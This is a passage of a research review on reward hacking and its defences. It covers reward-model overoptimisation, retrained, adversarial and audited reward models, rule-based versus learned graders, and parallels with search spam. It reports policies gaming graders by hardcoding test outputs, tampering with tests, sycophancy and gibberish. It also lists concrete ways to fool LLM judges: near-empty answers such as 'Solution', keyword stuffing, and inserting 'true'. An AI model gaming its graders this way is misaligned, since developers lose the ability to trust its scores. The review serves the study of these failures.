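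Wins were more evenly shared among the models than among the students. The best author on each query won about 35% of the rounds in the model contests and 65% in the student contests, where chance would give 25%. This may be weak evidence about language models in general, since all the players in a model contest were copies of one model with different personas, such as an English teacher or a professional editor.

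The models also copied more than the students, though the difference was small over the same number of rounds. After seven rounds, the students had an average of 3.8 different texts out of four, and the models had 3.75 or 3.6 depending on the prompt. Copying was greatest in a five-player contest between copies of Gemma 2, which ended with about half as many different texts as players. When Mordo and colleagues told Llama players not to copy, the texts varied more but were rated lower for quality and relevance in most rounds.

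Unlike the 2017 contest, these contests mostly settled, with the models changing their texts less and less. Identical models may have stopped generating new variations, so this is only weak evidence for an equilibrium. All of these patterns depended heavily on the choice of model but little on the ranking function. Human judges rated the models' texts higher than the students', but quality tended to decline slightly in the five-player contests.

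Documents do not always become more alike over repeated rounds. In Gao and colleagues' *CHASE*, their similarity hardly rose over 20 rounds, although the winners became easier to tell from the losers. The simulated authors tried to match the winners on five measured features without copying text, and only about 29% of the losing documents changed in each round.

*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) simulated five rounds between a supplier, who rewrites product pages so that an AI answer will cite them, and a platform that warns its model about such rewriting. The warning soon lost most of its effect. The rewritten pages accumulated unsupported claims, and both the pages and the answers became worse than without any rewriting. In *CHASE*, by contrast, average quality mostly held up, probably partly because the rewriting model was told to preserve facts and invent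 nothing.

Xu and colleagues also explain why a platform might tolerate some manipulation. If good pages often show the same signs of manipulation as bad ones, penalising those signs demotes good pages too. When the correlation between quality and these signs is high enough, the best penalty is zero. Their remedy rewards honest work by subtracting credit from a page's suspicion score for each checkable fact that a rewrite takes from the original page and makes easier to find. On a combined measure of defence and usefulness, this beat the strongest alternative by an average of 12.1 percentage points. A language model counts the facts, so suppliers could learn to game the count, but a cap limits how much credit one rewrite can receive.

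False claims can also persist because the feedback contains no evidence against them. In *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026), AI agents representing some of a hundred simulated websites rewrote short profiles to attract requests, and learned only from the requests they won. Claims about what a site offered kept winning requests, and so stayed in its profile, even if no answer ever cited the site's documents.

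### What small contests leave out

The contests have only a handful of authors, who can edit text but can't buy links, cloak a page or rent space on a trusted site. This leaves them few exploits to move between, so the contests provide little evidence about the kind of displacement seen in web search. The authors also can't give up, as unprofitable spammers do. A policy in training can't give up either, so in this respect the contests resemble AI training more than they resemble the web.

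*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, notes that a tactic's gains can shrink as more authors adopt it, and recommends testing each tactic with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of documents using it. An experiment in which only one author optimises may greatly overstate the long-run benefit.

Eight rounds are too few to show a slow cycle, particularly when the researchers changed the ranking after the first round and the payoffs in the fifth. The contests between models lasted longer, but the players had nothing at stake and were motivated only by a prompt. *RLRF* (2025) found that models trained on feedback from the ranking program outperformed models that were only prompted. Contests between prompted models therefore probably underestimate what a determined author, or a policy in training, could find.

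### Patching written regulations

Regulations, like reward functions, set measurable conditions but only partly state their purpose. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained language models in 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of these, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They planted loopholes in the other 40.

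In each of ten training iterations, the model read the rules and scoring criteria and wrote six plans for getting a high score. The prompts did not include any request for loopholes. A second language model translated each plan into actions and calculated the score. The system then turned each successful exploit into a written patch and added it to the rules. Later plans that violated any patch earned no reward.

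On the real regulations, the trained model's plans matched 61.25% of the historical amendments. The same model without training matched 53.75% when it wrote all sixty plans at once and saw no new patches. The model could therefore find most of these loopholes without training, possibly because its pretraining data described them. On the planted loopholes, the trained model did no better than the best method without training.

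This may explain why a KL penalty, which mainly deters behaviour that was rare to begin with, hardly helped. In tests on three regulations, the model found 70% of the historical loopholes without the penalty and 67–73% with it, depending on the penalty's strength.

Liu and colleagues state that the cycle of loopholes and patches "does not converge to stability". The 61.25% figure can't test this, because it measures how many known loopholes the model found and not whether the search died down. The relevant evidence comes from five real regulations on which they extended training to 100 iterations:

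| Regulation | Distinct loopholes found | Iteration with the best score | Plans that passed in the last iteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Pharmaceutical patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

New loopholes kept appearing until the end, which supports the statement in one sense. But the best scores all came in the first half of training, and with six plans per iteration, the last column works out to one pass in thirty plans. If passing means complying with the patches, as it appears to, the model had almost stopped finding exploits that the rules still allowed. This looks more like a contest settling at a low level of cheating, as in the fifth prediction, than one that never settles.

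The same numbers can be read less favourably, because the rules had gained between 12 and 58 patches by the end, and these may have blocked honest plans too. Scoring a fixed set of honest plans after every patch would show whether they had.

The training method also kept the search going artificially by rewarding each permitted plan partly for its rank among the six, so the best of a poor batch still earned more than the others.

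The plans themselves are better evidence that patching failed. On pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, the model kept the same exploit and reworded it to suit each patch. Many patches banned a particular way of earning points without closing the gap that made it possible. This supports the second prediction, displacement, and shows that an exploit can survive narrow patches even while its score falls.

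## Experiments on learned reward models: fixed, retrained and adversarially trained

Liu and colleagues patched their simulated regulations by adding clauses, but a learned reward model has no written rules, so developers change it mainly by training it on more judgements. Researchers have compared three approaches: keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains, retraining it as the policy changes, and training it on exploits that another model finds.

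### Early results, 2018 to 2022

The oldest of these comparisons is *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained policies to play nine Atari games without access to the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict which clip the annotator would prefer. The annotator kept judging new clips as the policy improved. In most runs the annotator was a program that judged clips by the game's real score, so the researchers could check what the reward model had learned.

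Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy had a fully trained reward model from its first step, but it did not score significantly better in any game than policies whose reward model had kept learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it scored much worse, with the predicted reward still rising while the real score collapsed. When the reward model kept learning, the annotator could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common. Those runs still had temporary drops, but persistent reward hacking appeared only with a frozen reward model.

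The frozen model probably failed because its clips didn't cover enough situations. They came from the old policy's play, and a new policy starting from scratch could reach situations the old one had never met. The researchers reported no collapse in the other six games, where training also lasted 50 million steps. The first prediction therefore needs to be qualified, because a fixed reward model doesn't always fail before training ends.

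Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

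They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

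The starting policy scores 0. $\alpha$ determines the early gains, and $\beta$ determines how quickly they shrink. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The gain peaks where its slope reaches zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, so the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance.

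In practice best-of-$n$ seldom gets that far, because its KL divergence, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, grows very slowly with $n$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gold score would peak at $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers per question, but losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, by contrast, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run whose true score peaked after 1,000 steps would have lost all its gains by about step 2,700, and its proxy score would probably still be rising.

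Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They also found that larger reward models, and reward models trained on more comparisons, were more robust to optimisation. The policy's size mattered surprisingly little, with the gold score peaking at almost the same distance for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

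The KL penalty did no better than stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any distance from that point the gold score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result fits the earlier point that the penalty applies as strongly to real improvements as to exploits.

They attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart's law, in which optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and expected that the curves might not hold for models that could. Rogero's review reports that current models do reason about fooling the grader, so the 2022 curves are a poor guide to those models.

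### Fixed reward models in current use

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes the field as moving from separately trained reward models to ones updated along with the policy. But fixed ones are still in use. The training recipe for *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an open, off-the-shelf reward model with 8 billion parameters and subtracted a penalty for length. The developers monitored the reward on a separate set of prompts and released the model from iteration 29. That check can reveal overfitting to the training prompts. However, if the same reward model scores the responses to both sets of prompts, the check will miss an exploit that works on any prompt.

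Some developers have also dropped the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. This is less risky than it sounds if Gao and colleagues were right that early stopping has the same effect as the penalty, but how developers decide when to stop then matters a lot.

Updating the reward model can also make things worse. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a frozen reward model in small simulated environments. The policy did well where the model had already captured the true reward, but in one environment where it hadn't, the policy hacked it and performance collapsed. Further training of this reward model would not have helped, because the new data would have come from the flawed reward signal and taught it to reward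 the exploit. Retraining therefore needs a better source of judgements than the reward it is meant to correct.

### What each new round of judgements adds

Gao and colleagues' formula can be used to forecast roughly how much retraining helps. Suppose the developer divides the same distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh judgements before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the true score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. If $d$ is the distance at which a single round's score peaks, that score is $\beta d$. Two rounds would therefore score 1.69 times as much, three rounds 2.10 times and four rounds 2.39 times, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

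Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, most of their reward models had 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion replaced people. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model, followed by a new policy.

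With the best settings, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed in each round, but the gains began to level off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. This matches the general shape of the forecast, though the experiment doesn't test its exact percentages. The rounds differed most at large distances from the starting policy. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point, as long as each round restarted from the original policy.

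Training each reward model on the judgements from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round that model had four times as much data as the first, and Gao and colleagues had already shown that more data helps. Training on only the latest round's judgements is a fairer test of retraining. That version had no more data than the first round and still did much better, so fresh judgements help even without a larger dataset. The advantage of keeping the old judgements also fits Dalvi and colleagues' repeated spam game.

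The starting policy also mattered. Restarting from the original policy each round was the safest option. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model may therefore fail to correct a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one.

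Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't cover this cycle. There is therefore no guarantee that the levelling-off, which was observed over four rounds with small models, would continue in a fifth.

Developers can also update the reward model much more often. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on simulated human judgements, which came from a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their baseline collected every judgement on the starting policy's answers. A second method retrained the reward model and policy after every 25,600 judgements, and a third updated both after every 64. The full version of the third method also chose which answers to compare by how much the judgement would reduce its uncertainty. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, it matched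 the baseline's performance with 200,000.

That tenfold saving comes from combining frequent updates with better-chosen comparisons. Frequent updating also caused earlier methods of this kind to collapse after improving for a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. They scored the final policies with the same simulated person that had supplied the judgements, so the experiment could not reveal whether a policy had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes.

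*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the developers collected recent conversations and new human preferences, retrained their reward models and then trained the chat model. In week-long trials with real users, seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement over a baseline. The largest increases were 8.8% in how widely people used the product and 19.4% in how deeply they used it.

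The remaining release did not increase engagement, so retraining the reward model before every release doesn't guarantee an improvement. Nie and colleagues also guard against reward hacking by scoring candidate versions with two reward models, using only one of them in the reinforcement learning. That check may miss some exploits, because both models were trained on the same human preferences. The trials measured what real users did, but engagement is also a proxy, and a chatbot might raise it by keeping people talking in ways that do them no good.

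The judgements in all three studies came from outside the contest between policy and reward model, either from people or from a much larger model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* instead proposes improving the reward model with the policy's own answers, using the average reward for a group of answers as an anchor. This is cheaper than collecting new judgements, but it's unclear how it would correct an error that affects the whole group. Wang and colleagues warn that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up with shared blind spots. The contest can then end, and the score stabilise, with the exploit still in place.

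### Searching for exploits in advance

With retraining, the developer corrects an exploit only after the policy has found it. In adversarial training, the developer trains a second policy to find exploits before the main policy does, and adds them to the reward model's training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this without asking people to label the exploits.

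Their method uses the target reward model $R_1$ and a second reward model $R_2$. The attacking policy earns

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

as long as $R_1$ scores its answer above the average for an ordinary answer to the same prompt. Otherwise it earns much less. Since $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, the attacker gained most from answers that the second model scored terribly and the target still rated above average.

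The researchers kept only answers on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each one with a good ordinary answer, labelled the ordinary answer as better, and added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data. Then they trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

The attack worked against leading reward models. Human judges confirmed that the target had scored the worse answer higher in 100% of the sampled pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. Each model had a different weakness. Skywork's gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, which closely resembles keyword stuffing. The smaller Nemotron still gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one rewarded answers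 without punctuation. Exploits for one model mostly failed on the others.

Ordinary training rarely produced anything this bad. When the researchers trained a policy for three times as long as was useful, only about 8% of its answers counted as successful attacks in their simulated test. Most of the others were good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. An attacker's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a normal policy would cheat.

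The better test is to train a normal policy on the new reward model. With adversarial training, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as without it, but its best performance was only slightly higher. Adversarial training tripled the compute, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. The new reward model scored slightly better on a standard test of ordinary comparisons, 84.0% against 83.3%, so the patch did not noticeably hurt honest answers. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs reduced performance, probably because the exploits were too similar to one another.

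Some exploits probably remained when the attack failed after two rounds, because the attack finds an error only if the second reward model scores the answer differently. It therefore misses any mistake that both models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Models trained on the same human preferences probably share quite a few mistakes, such as scoring flattery too highly.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) supports the main result with Llama policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Policies trained on the hardened reward models drifted less from their starting behaviour, and an AI judge preferred their answers.

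### A separate auditor

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* also trains an attacker, called the Hacker, but leaves the reward model alone and trains a separate detector. This Auditor estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

$$R(x,y) + 0.5\,\log A(x,y)$$

minus a KL penalty that keeps its text plausible. A response that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses only 0.05 points, while one at 1% loses 2.3. The Hacker therefore has to find responses that score highly and also look genuine.

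The Auditor's input is the reward model's internal activations just before the last step reduces them to a single score, not the response itself. This helps because two responses can get the same score for different reasons. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring responses, the reward model gave an average of 0.91 to genuine responses and 0.89 to exploits. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21, and those of GPT-4, which judged the text alone, were 0.78 and 0.34.

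Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are good, so the researchers picked out examples of cheating by giving each response a suspicion score of $(1 - C)\,G$. Here $G$ is how far the response's reward exceeds that of the answer people preferred, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ measures how closely the direction of the change in activations matches that of the change from the rejected answer to the preferred one. When $G$ is 1, a response scores 0.1 if $C$ is 0.9 and 1 if $C$ is 0.

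The Auditor also trains on a store of up to 1,000 past exploits that it had failed to detect. This should stop it from forgetting old tricks the way Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter did. When the store could hold only 250 exploits, the final policy's rate of cheating on code rose from 18.4% to 25.0%. But the researchers discard exploits that the Auditor now detects easily, so an old trick could in principle still come back.

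In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a fresh policy on the gated reward

$$R(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. If $\gamma$ is 2, a response with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps 4%.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Code gaming | Code problems solved | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
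| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| With a stronger KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| With Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training | 36.4% | 37.3% | 47.6% | 72.8 |
| With a reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 32.3% | 36.8% | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| With the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% | 36.4% | 78.6 |

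Code gaming means passing the visible tests by hardcoding the expected outputs or tampering with the tests. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The other two model families, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, showed the same pattern.

The last two rows both use the Hacker's exploits, so the difference of 13.9 points in code gaming comes from training a separate detector on them. The researchers argue that a policy can eventually get round a retrained reward model, whereas the Auditor checks every response throughout training. But the Auditor is frozen in the second stage too, and a retrained reward model also scores every response. A likelier explanation is that the Auditor only has to detect exploits, and that multiplying the reward by its verdict removes almost all the reward for an exploit.

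A stronger KL penalty reduced cheating but also lowered honest performance. This fits the fourth prediction, that patches will also reduce honest performance. The Auditor avoided this loss, apparently because it singled out individual responses, but at higher values of $\gamma$ it began to suppress good responses as well.

There is also little sign of concealment, the third prediction. GPT-4 classified the code gaming, and hidden tests measured how many problems the policy really solved. Neither measure was part of the training reward, and both improved. GPT-4 probably missed some cheating, but it's hard to see how that cheating would have raised the score on the hidden tests.

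On the fifth prediction, cheating fell a long way, but the final rate of 18.4% was still almost five times the rate before reinforcement learning.

### Cheating transfers further than detection

The researchers also trained the Hacker on one kind of task and tested it on the others. Training it on code gaming alone raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. (The starting rates match those of Llama-2-7B, so the figures probably describe that older model.)

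The Hacker may have learned a general habit of pursuing whatever the scorer rewards, or hard training on a narrow task may damage a model's behaviour more broadly. Comparing the Hacker with a model trained just as hard on honest solutions to the same problems would help to separate these explanations. Under either one, blocking one exploit can leave a policy that is more likely to cheat elsewhere, which would make displacement easier.

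Detection transferred less well. The researchers measured it by AUC, the probability that the Auditor ranks a randomly chosen genuine response above a randomly chosen exploit. Random guessing scores 0.5. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, scored 0.75–0.77. When the training or test task was code, scores fell to 0.55–0.62, only a little better than chance.

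The Auditor trained on sycophancy was poor at detecting code gaming, but using it in training still reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. One trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. An Auditor trained on all three tasks did almost as well on each as one trained on that task alone, reducing code gaming to 21.4%. A developer can therefore cover several kinds of cheating with one Auditor, but needs examples of each kind. This puts the developer at a disadvantage, because the policy can extend its cheating to a domain where nobody has collected examples yet.

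Inspecting the policy after training still requires known examples of hacking. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, compare a model's responses before and after reinforcement learning and reconstruct a reward that would explain the change. They then break this reward into separate features and look for those unusually active in hacked responses. The method detected hacked outputs with over 90% precision, but it starts from a small set of known hacks of each kind, which would not include a kind of cheating that nobody has recognised.

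### Does a frozen auditor stay robust?

The auditing paper claims that freezing the Auditor is safe because ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the Hacker did. The final policy's reward has no separate term for evading detection, but it is multiplied by a power of $A$, so the policy still gains by raising $A$, whether it becomes more honest or only looks more honest.

The strength of this incentive depends on the response. Consider a response that earns a reward of 1 before gating, with $\gamma = 2$. If the Auditor scores it 0.2, the Hacker gains about 0.025 from raising that score by 0.01, while the final policy gains only 0.004. At a score of 0.9, the same increase gains the Hacker about 0.006 and the final policy 0.018. The final policy is therefore under much less pressure than the Hacker on blatant exploits, but about three times as much on responses that almost pass. Its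 KL penalty was also only half as strong as the Hacker's, which gave it more freedom to move away from the reference model.

The researchers' experiments give the claim some support. When they trained a Hacker on the gated reward instead of its usual one, the Hacker's yield of verified exploits fell from 71% to 44%. The gated reward evidently encourages cheating less, but still does so considerably. In the main experiments, the true performance of policies trained with the Auditor kept improving or stayed closely tied to the score, so the Auditor remained effective for at least the length of those runs.

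The auditing experiments did not include an attack on the finished Auditor. Researchers could freeze it, train a new Hacker to evade it until the Hacker stops improving, and then check the results with hidden tests. Ibarz and colleagues ran a similar test on nine frozen reward models, and three failed. The models in the auditing experiments had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a more capable policy might find exploits that the original Hacker never tried. Until someone runs such a test on the Auditor, the claim is plausible for models like these but unproven for larger ones.

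Freezing also makes the Auditor hard to combine with retraining. The Auditor learns to interpret the activations of one particular reward model, and retraining that model on each round of new judgements changes those activations. A developer who wanted both defences would probably have to train a new Auditor after every round.

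## Fixed rules compared with learned graders

For some tasks, developers can score answers with a hand-written program, which avoids much of the retraining and adversarial training that learned reward models need. Such a program is usually less likely than a learned grader to reward nonsense written to exploit it, but it rejects more good work. Search engine developers faced the same choice years before AI developers did.

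### Why Google kept most of its ranking signals hand-built

Some of the first learned graders in search looked for spam instead of ranking pages. Spirin and Han's *Survey on Web Spam Detection* describes one that Fetterly and colleagues built from measurable properties of a page's content. It combined ten decision trees, each trained to concentrate on pages the earlier trees had misclassified. It caught 86.2% of spam pages and correctly passed 97.8% of non-spam pages.

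Because most pages are legitimate, about one in seven of the pages flagged at those rates would be a false alarm. The same group found that 13.8% of English-language pages were spam, so in a thousand such pages the classifier would catch 119 of the 138 spam pages and wrongly flag 19 of the 862 legitimate ones. As in the TrustRank experiment, the test pages also came from spammers who had not yet encountered the method being tested. Google later built its own learned spam detector, SpamBrain, but has not published error rates that would allow a comparison.

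Google has been more cautious about learned ranking. *USA v Google* (2023), a transcript from the company's antitrust trial, contains testimony by Pandu Nayak, a senior search engineer. Google began using deep learning in ranking in 2015. One of its models, RankBrain, adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 results, partly because it is expensive to run. The government's lawyer showed Nayak an internal 2019 presentation that ruled out handing ranking over entirely to deep learning because it was "still a black box". Nayak agreed that doing so would be risky for any company and said it would make the system "very hard to control".

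According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), notes that became a court exhibit, Google engineers hand-crafted almost every signal except RankBrain and a language model called DeepRank. Hand-crafting a signal usually meant fitting a curve to page content, clicks or human ratings, and engineers could then inspect and change the curve. Kim said they did this so that Google would know what to fix if anything broke.

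The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describes one such repair. An early signal compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google had shown it. Links near the top got more clicks because of their position, so the signal reinforced the existing order of results. After engineers noticed this, one of them changed the calculation to account for position.

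Google's lawyers took part in both calls, which dealt partly with how easily rivals could copy Google's signals if the court made it share data, so the company had an interest in presenting the signals as hard to build and easy to copy. But the argument about repairs predates the trial. Search Engine Roundtable reported in March 2017 that Gary Illyes, also at Google, had said machine learning wouldn't take over most of the ranking because it was too hard to debug.

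It is less clear whether readable signals helped Google against spam. Kim considered them a big advantage over Microsoft, whose machine-learned ranking he described as hard to fix. But if Bing's engineers caused the steep fall in affiliate links in its results in 2023, they can evidently change their system quickly too. Readable signals may also help spammers. Kim thought outsiders with the right data could easily work out many of Google's curves and thresholds, and anyone who can copy a signal can probably work out how to game it.

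### Strict checkers and lenient graders

Unlike Google, which was mainly worried about repairs, the Chinese developer DeepSeek was worried about cheating. In January 2025, DeepSeek described training R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 reasoning model, with rule-based rewards. It said that neural reward models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the process. R1 itself still used learned reward models for general tasks that no simple program could check.

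Developers in 2026 also use both. Wang and colleagues describe programmatic checks for mathematics and code alongside learned reward models for other tasks.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule-based and learned verifiers on mathematics problems with known answers. They used GPT-4o's judgements as the ground truth, after checking that these agreed closely with people's. More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based verifiers accepted were correct, but these verifiers also rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one difficult dataset. A rule-based verifier may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", for example. These mistaken rejections became more common as the models being checked got stronger, probably because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule.

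In training, wrongly rejecting a good answer usually does less damage than wrongly accepting a bad one. Suppose a policy solves a share $p$ of its problems and the grader accepts a share $r$ of correct answers. Ignoring mistakes that the grader wrongly accepts, honest work earns an average reward of $pr$. A junk response that the grader accepts with probability $q$ pays better only if

$$q > pr$$

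A strict checker keeps $q$ close to zero, so rejecting 14% of correct answers slows learning without giving the policy a reason to produce junk. With a learned grader, whether junk earns more reward than real attempts depends on how hard the problems are. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 54% of grade-school problems and 15% of competition problems. A policy that solves 90% of the grade-school problems would earn less reward by always giving that answer, but one that solves only 10% of the competition problems would earn more. Cheating can therefore have the largest advantage on the hardest tasks, even if the grader is harder to fool there.

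Huang and colleagues tried to recover the correct answers that the rules rejected. They had a small language model recheck each rejected answer, and an answer earned the reward if either check accepted it. With an off-the-shelf model as the second check, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone.

They then fine-tuned the second model to verify answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed test but worse in training. After about 450 steps the policy's reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's rating of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish. Its best benchmark average was only 55.6%, and training eventually collapsed.

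The rules could not prevent this because the answers they rejected went to the weaker check. With rules alone, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment for the whole run. This counts against the first prediction, that every fixed rule is eventually exploited, at least within one training run and for the final answers these rules check.

One learned verifier, xVerify, also held up. It gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with its 3-billion-parameter version as the second check, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. GPT-4o has weaknesses of its own, so an exploit could have fooled both graders. But the policy's results on a competition mathematics test also kept improving, which makes a serious hidden exploit unlikely.

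### What an exploit looks like

To exploit a fixed checker, a policy has to meet the checker's literal condition. For example, if the checker tests only the final answer, the policy can make up its reasoning but still has to get the answer right. A policy can exploit a learned grader with absurd output, as long as the output has the features that tend to go with approval.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with ten nearly empty responses. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were openings such as "Thought process:" or the word "Solution" in several languages. The graders saw each response with the question and the correct answer, and had only to decide whether the response matched. The table gives the share of these responses that they accepted, across five sets of questions:

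| Grader | Average | Worst response on any set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned as a verifier | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with examples of empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These models are old, and current ones may well do better, but developers were using models like them to supply training rewards at the time.

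Keyword stuffing also works on some language models. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) inserted a search query at a random position in passages of 100 randomly chosen words. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant", the highest of four grades. When the researchers used real but irrelevant passages instead, GPT-4 rated more of them above the lowest grade, but usually only one grade above it. The newer GPT-4o was much harder to fool, especially with random words.

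Keyword stuffing works differently against language-model graders than against tf-idf. Under tf-idf, one copy of a query counts for less in a longer text. Alaofi and colleagues found no consistent pattern when they tested language models on passages of 200 and 400 words, except that GPT-4 made more mistakes on the longer ones. The inserted words can also be in a different language from the search. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) inserted queries in eight languages. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B overrated 31% of passages with the Vietnamese versions and 27% with the English ones. A simple word count would give a Vietnamese copy of an English query almost no credit, so the language model's wider understanding created an exploit that the older rule didn't have.

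Some keywords can raise a document's rank even though they have nothing to do with the topic. Some ranking models receive a query and a document followed by "Relevant:", and rank the document by the probability that the next word is "true". *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (2024) found that adding "true" to a document could significantly improve its rank, whatever the query was.

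### How people and policies find exploits

Anyone who can read a rule can look for what it leaves out, but finding the gaps in a learned grader takes trial and error, and training a policy is one way to do it. Zhao and colleagues discovered their empty answers when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, or word fragments, and consisted of phrases like "Solution", which the grader kept rewarding. The researchers then tried phrases with similar meanings and found more exploits. For example, GPT-4o marked "Mental process" correct on 16.1% of grade-school problems.

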